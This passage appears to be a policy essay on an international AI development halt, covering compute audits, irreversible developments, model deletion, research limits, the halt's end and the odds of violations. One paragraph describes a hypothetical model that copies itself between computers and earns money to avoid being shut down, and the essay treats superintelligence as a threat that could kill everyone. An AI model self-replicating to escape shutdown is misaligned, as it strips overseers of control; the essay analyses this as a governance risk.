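Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half of all the company's compute goes to serving customers. Each company would log what its chips were doing, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think companies determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

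A 6% error might be acceptable for a slowdown, but it is too large for a halt. At a company with a million chips, it could amount to 60,000 chips, which is within Barnett's range for the number needed to train a leading model.

### How governments could lose the option

In an analysis published in August 2026, Barnett examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. He lists 15 developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

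| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Strength of the cap | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need far less training compute | Developers learn to train across scattered sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can sustain itself | | |
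| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries or they go to war | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement lacks credibility |

The ratings in the table are Barnett's judgments, and he has no way to test most of them. They fit what happened with earlier technologies, where governments changed their minds about reactors and landmines but could not erase the knowledge of how to build them. The ratings also suggest that waiting is risky, because a serious accident could remove most of the political obstacles to a halt, but some of the technical ones might be permanent by then. Barnett adds that this could happen without anyone noticing, because researchers can't measure how many untracked chips are too many or know what a model will be able to do before they train it.

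He therefore recommends steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments could require chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing rather than buy chips, and keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places. These steps would cost much less than a halt, so people who think superintelligence is unlikely might accept them as insurance. They would also give a few governments and cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

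### Once a model exists

Stopping a training run means finding tens of thousands of chips that work together for weeks or months, in one place or several. The finished model is much harder to control. Barnett notes that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

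Nobody knows how a developer could prove to a suspicious rival that it had deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors can watch engineers take a warhead apart and weigh the plutonium, but developers routinely make many copies of a model during training. If a developer had released the model to the public, even an honest attempt to recall it would fail. A model that could copy itself between computers and earn enough money to keep running would be even harder to eliminate. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even these might not work.

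This is the main reason the draft would stop training early and leave people free to run existing models. The draft assumes that none of those models is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can greatly speed up the development of a dangerous successor. The assumption was reasonable in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. A year later, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. If existing models already count as catastrophically dangerous, a halt would have to restrict how people use them, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips.

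### Power, surveillance and research

An agreement like this would give the United States and China, a one-party state, the final say over the world's most advanced computing. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse it, but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is in tension with MIRI's belief that nobody could control a superintelligence built with today's methods. It is more persuasive to people who think alignment might succeed, because they believe a small group really could end up with an obedient superintelligence. Shared control and public reporting could limit abuse, but other countries would find it hard to overrule the United States and China if the two agreed.

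The surveillance would at first be much narrower than Bostrom's "freedom tags", since few people own 16 advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, controls exports and restricts publication of some nuclear research. But if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try.

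Limits on research would therefore keep the surveillance from spreading. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative, because developers can make up for a lack of chips with better algorithms. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

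They think the limits could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its size, which is a reason for doubt. Interviews with researchers would also be much less useful once AI could do the research.

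The limits could also hold back safety work. Regulators would have to decide whether a proposal that served both safety and commerce, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, was alignment research or forbidden progress. If they usually rejected such proposals, the halt would lose much of its purpose.

### When the halt ends

The draft would let factories keep making chips. If the world's stock doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would resume with 32 times as much computing power and could make several years' progress very quickly. Bostrom warns about this sudden leap, which resembles termination shock in geoengineering.

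Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in small steps and testing models at each one, or by allowing only the jointly monitored project to go ahead at first. Limits on research would also help, because developers would have fewer new algorithms to try. But these measures depend on the halt ending in an orderly way. A country that withdrew from the agreement, as Finland did from the landmine treaty, would have its data centres ready to use.

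Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and enforcement. They acknowledge that this could leave other countries little time to respond if one broke away. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But people would also lose the AI services they already use, which would make the agreement much harder to win support for.

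### What one violation could do

A ban on nuclear power would reduce the total danger even if one country broke it, though an accident there could still harm its neighbours. France kept its reactors after Germany decided to close its own, and this didn't lead Germany to reopen them. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one project anywhere could kill everyone, including people in the countries that complied with a ban.

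Small chances of failure then add up. Suppose ten countries are each able to cheat, and each has a 1% chance every year of secretly building a superintelligence. The chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years is

0.99^(10 × 20) ≈ 13%

If inspection and enforcement cut the yearly chance of a violation to 0.1%, the chance that the halt holds rises to 82%. To last for decades, an agreement would need similar reliability, even as the number of chips needed for a violation kept falling.

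These figures cover only successful projects, and most attempts to cheat would fall well short of success. A secret team with few chips would start far behind, and other countries might find it in time. Even a halt that failed after 15 years would have given researchers that time to work on alignment, which could be very valuable.

A false suspicion could do as much damage as a real violation. The United States did not need to build germ weapons of its own when the Soviet Union cheated on the ban. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret AI project might have to choose between trusting the inspectors and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves.
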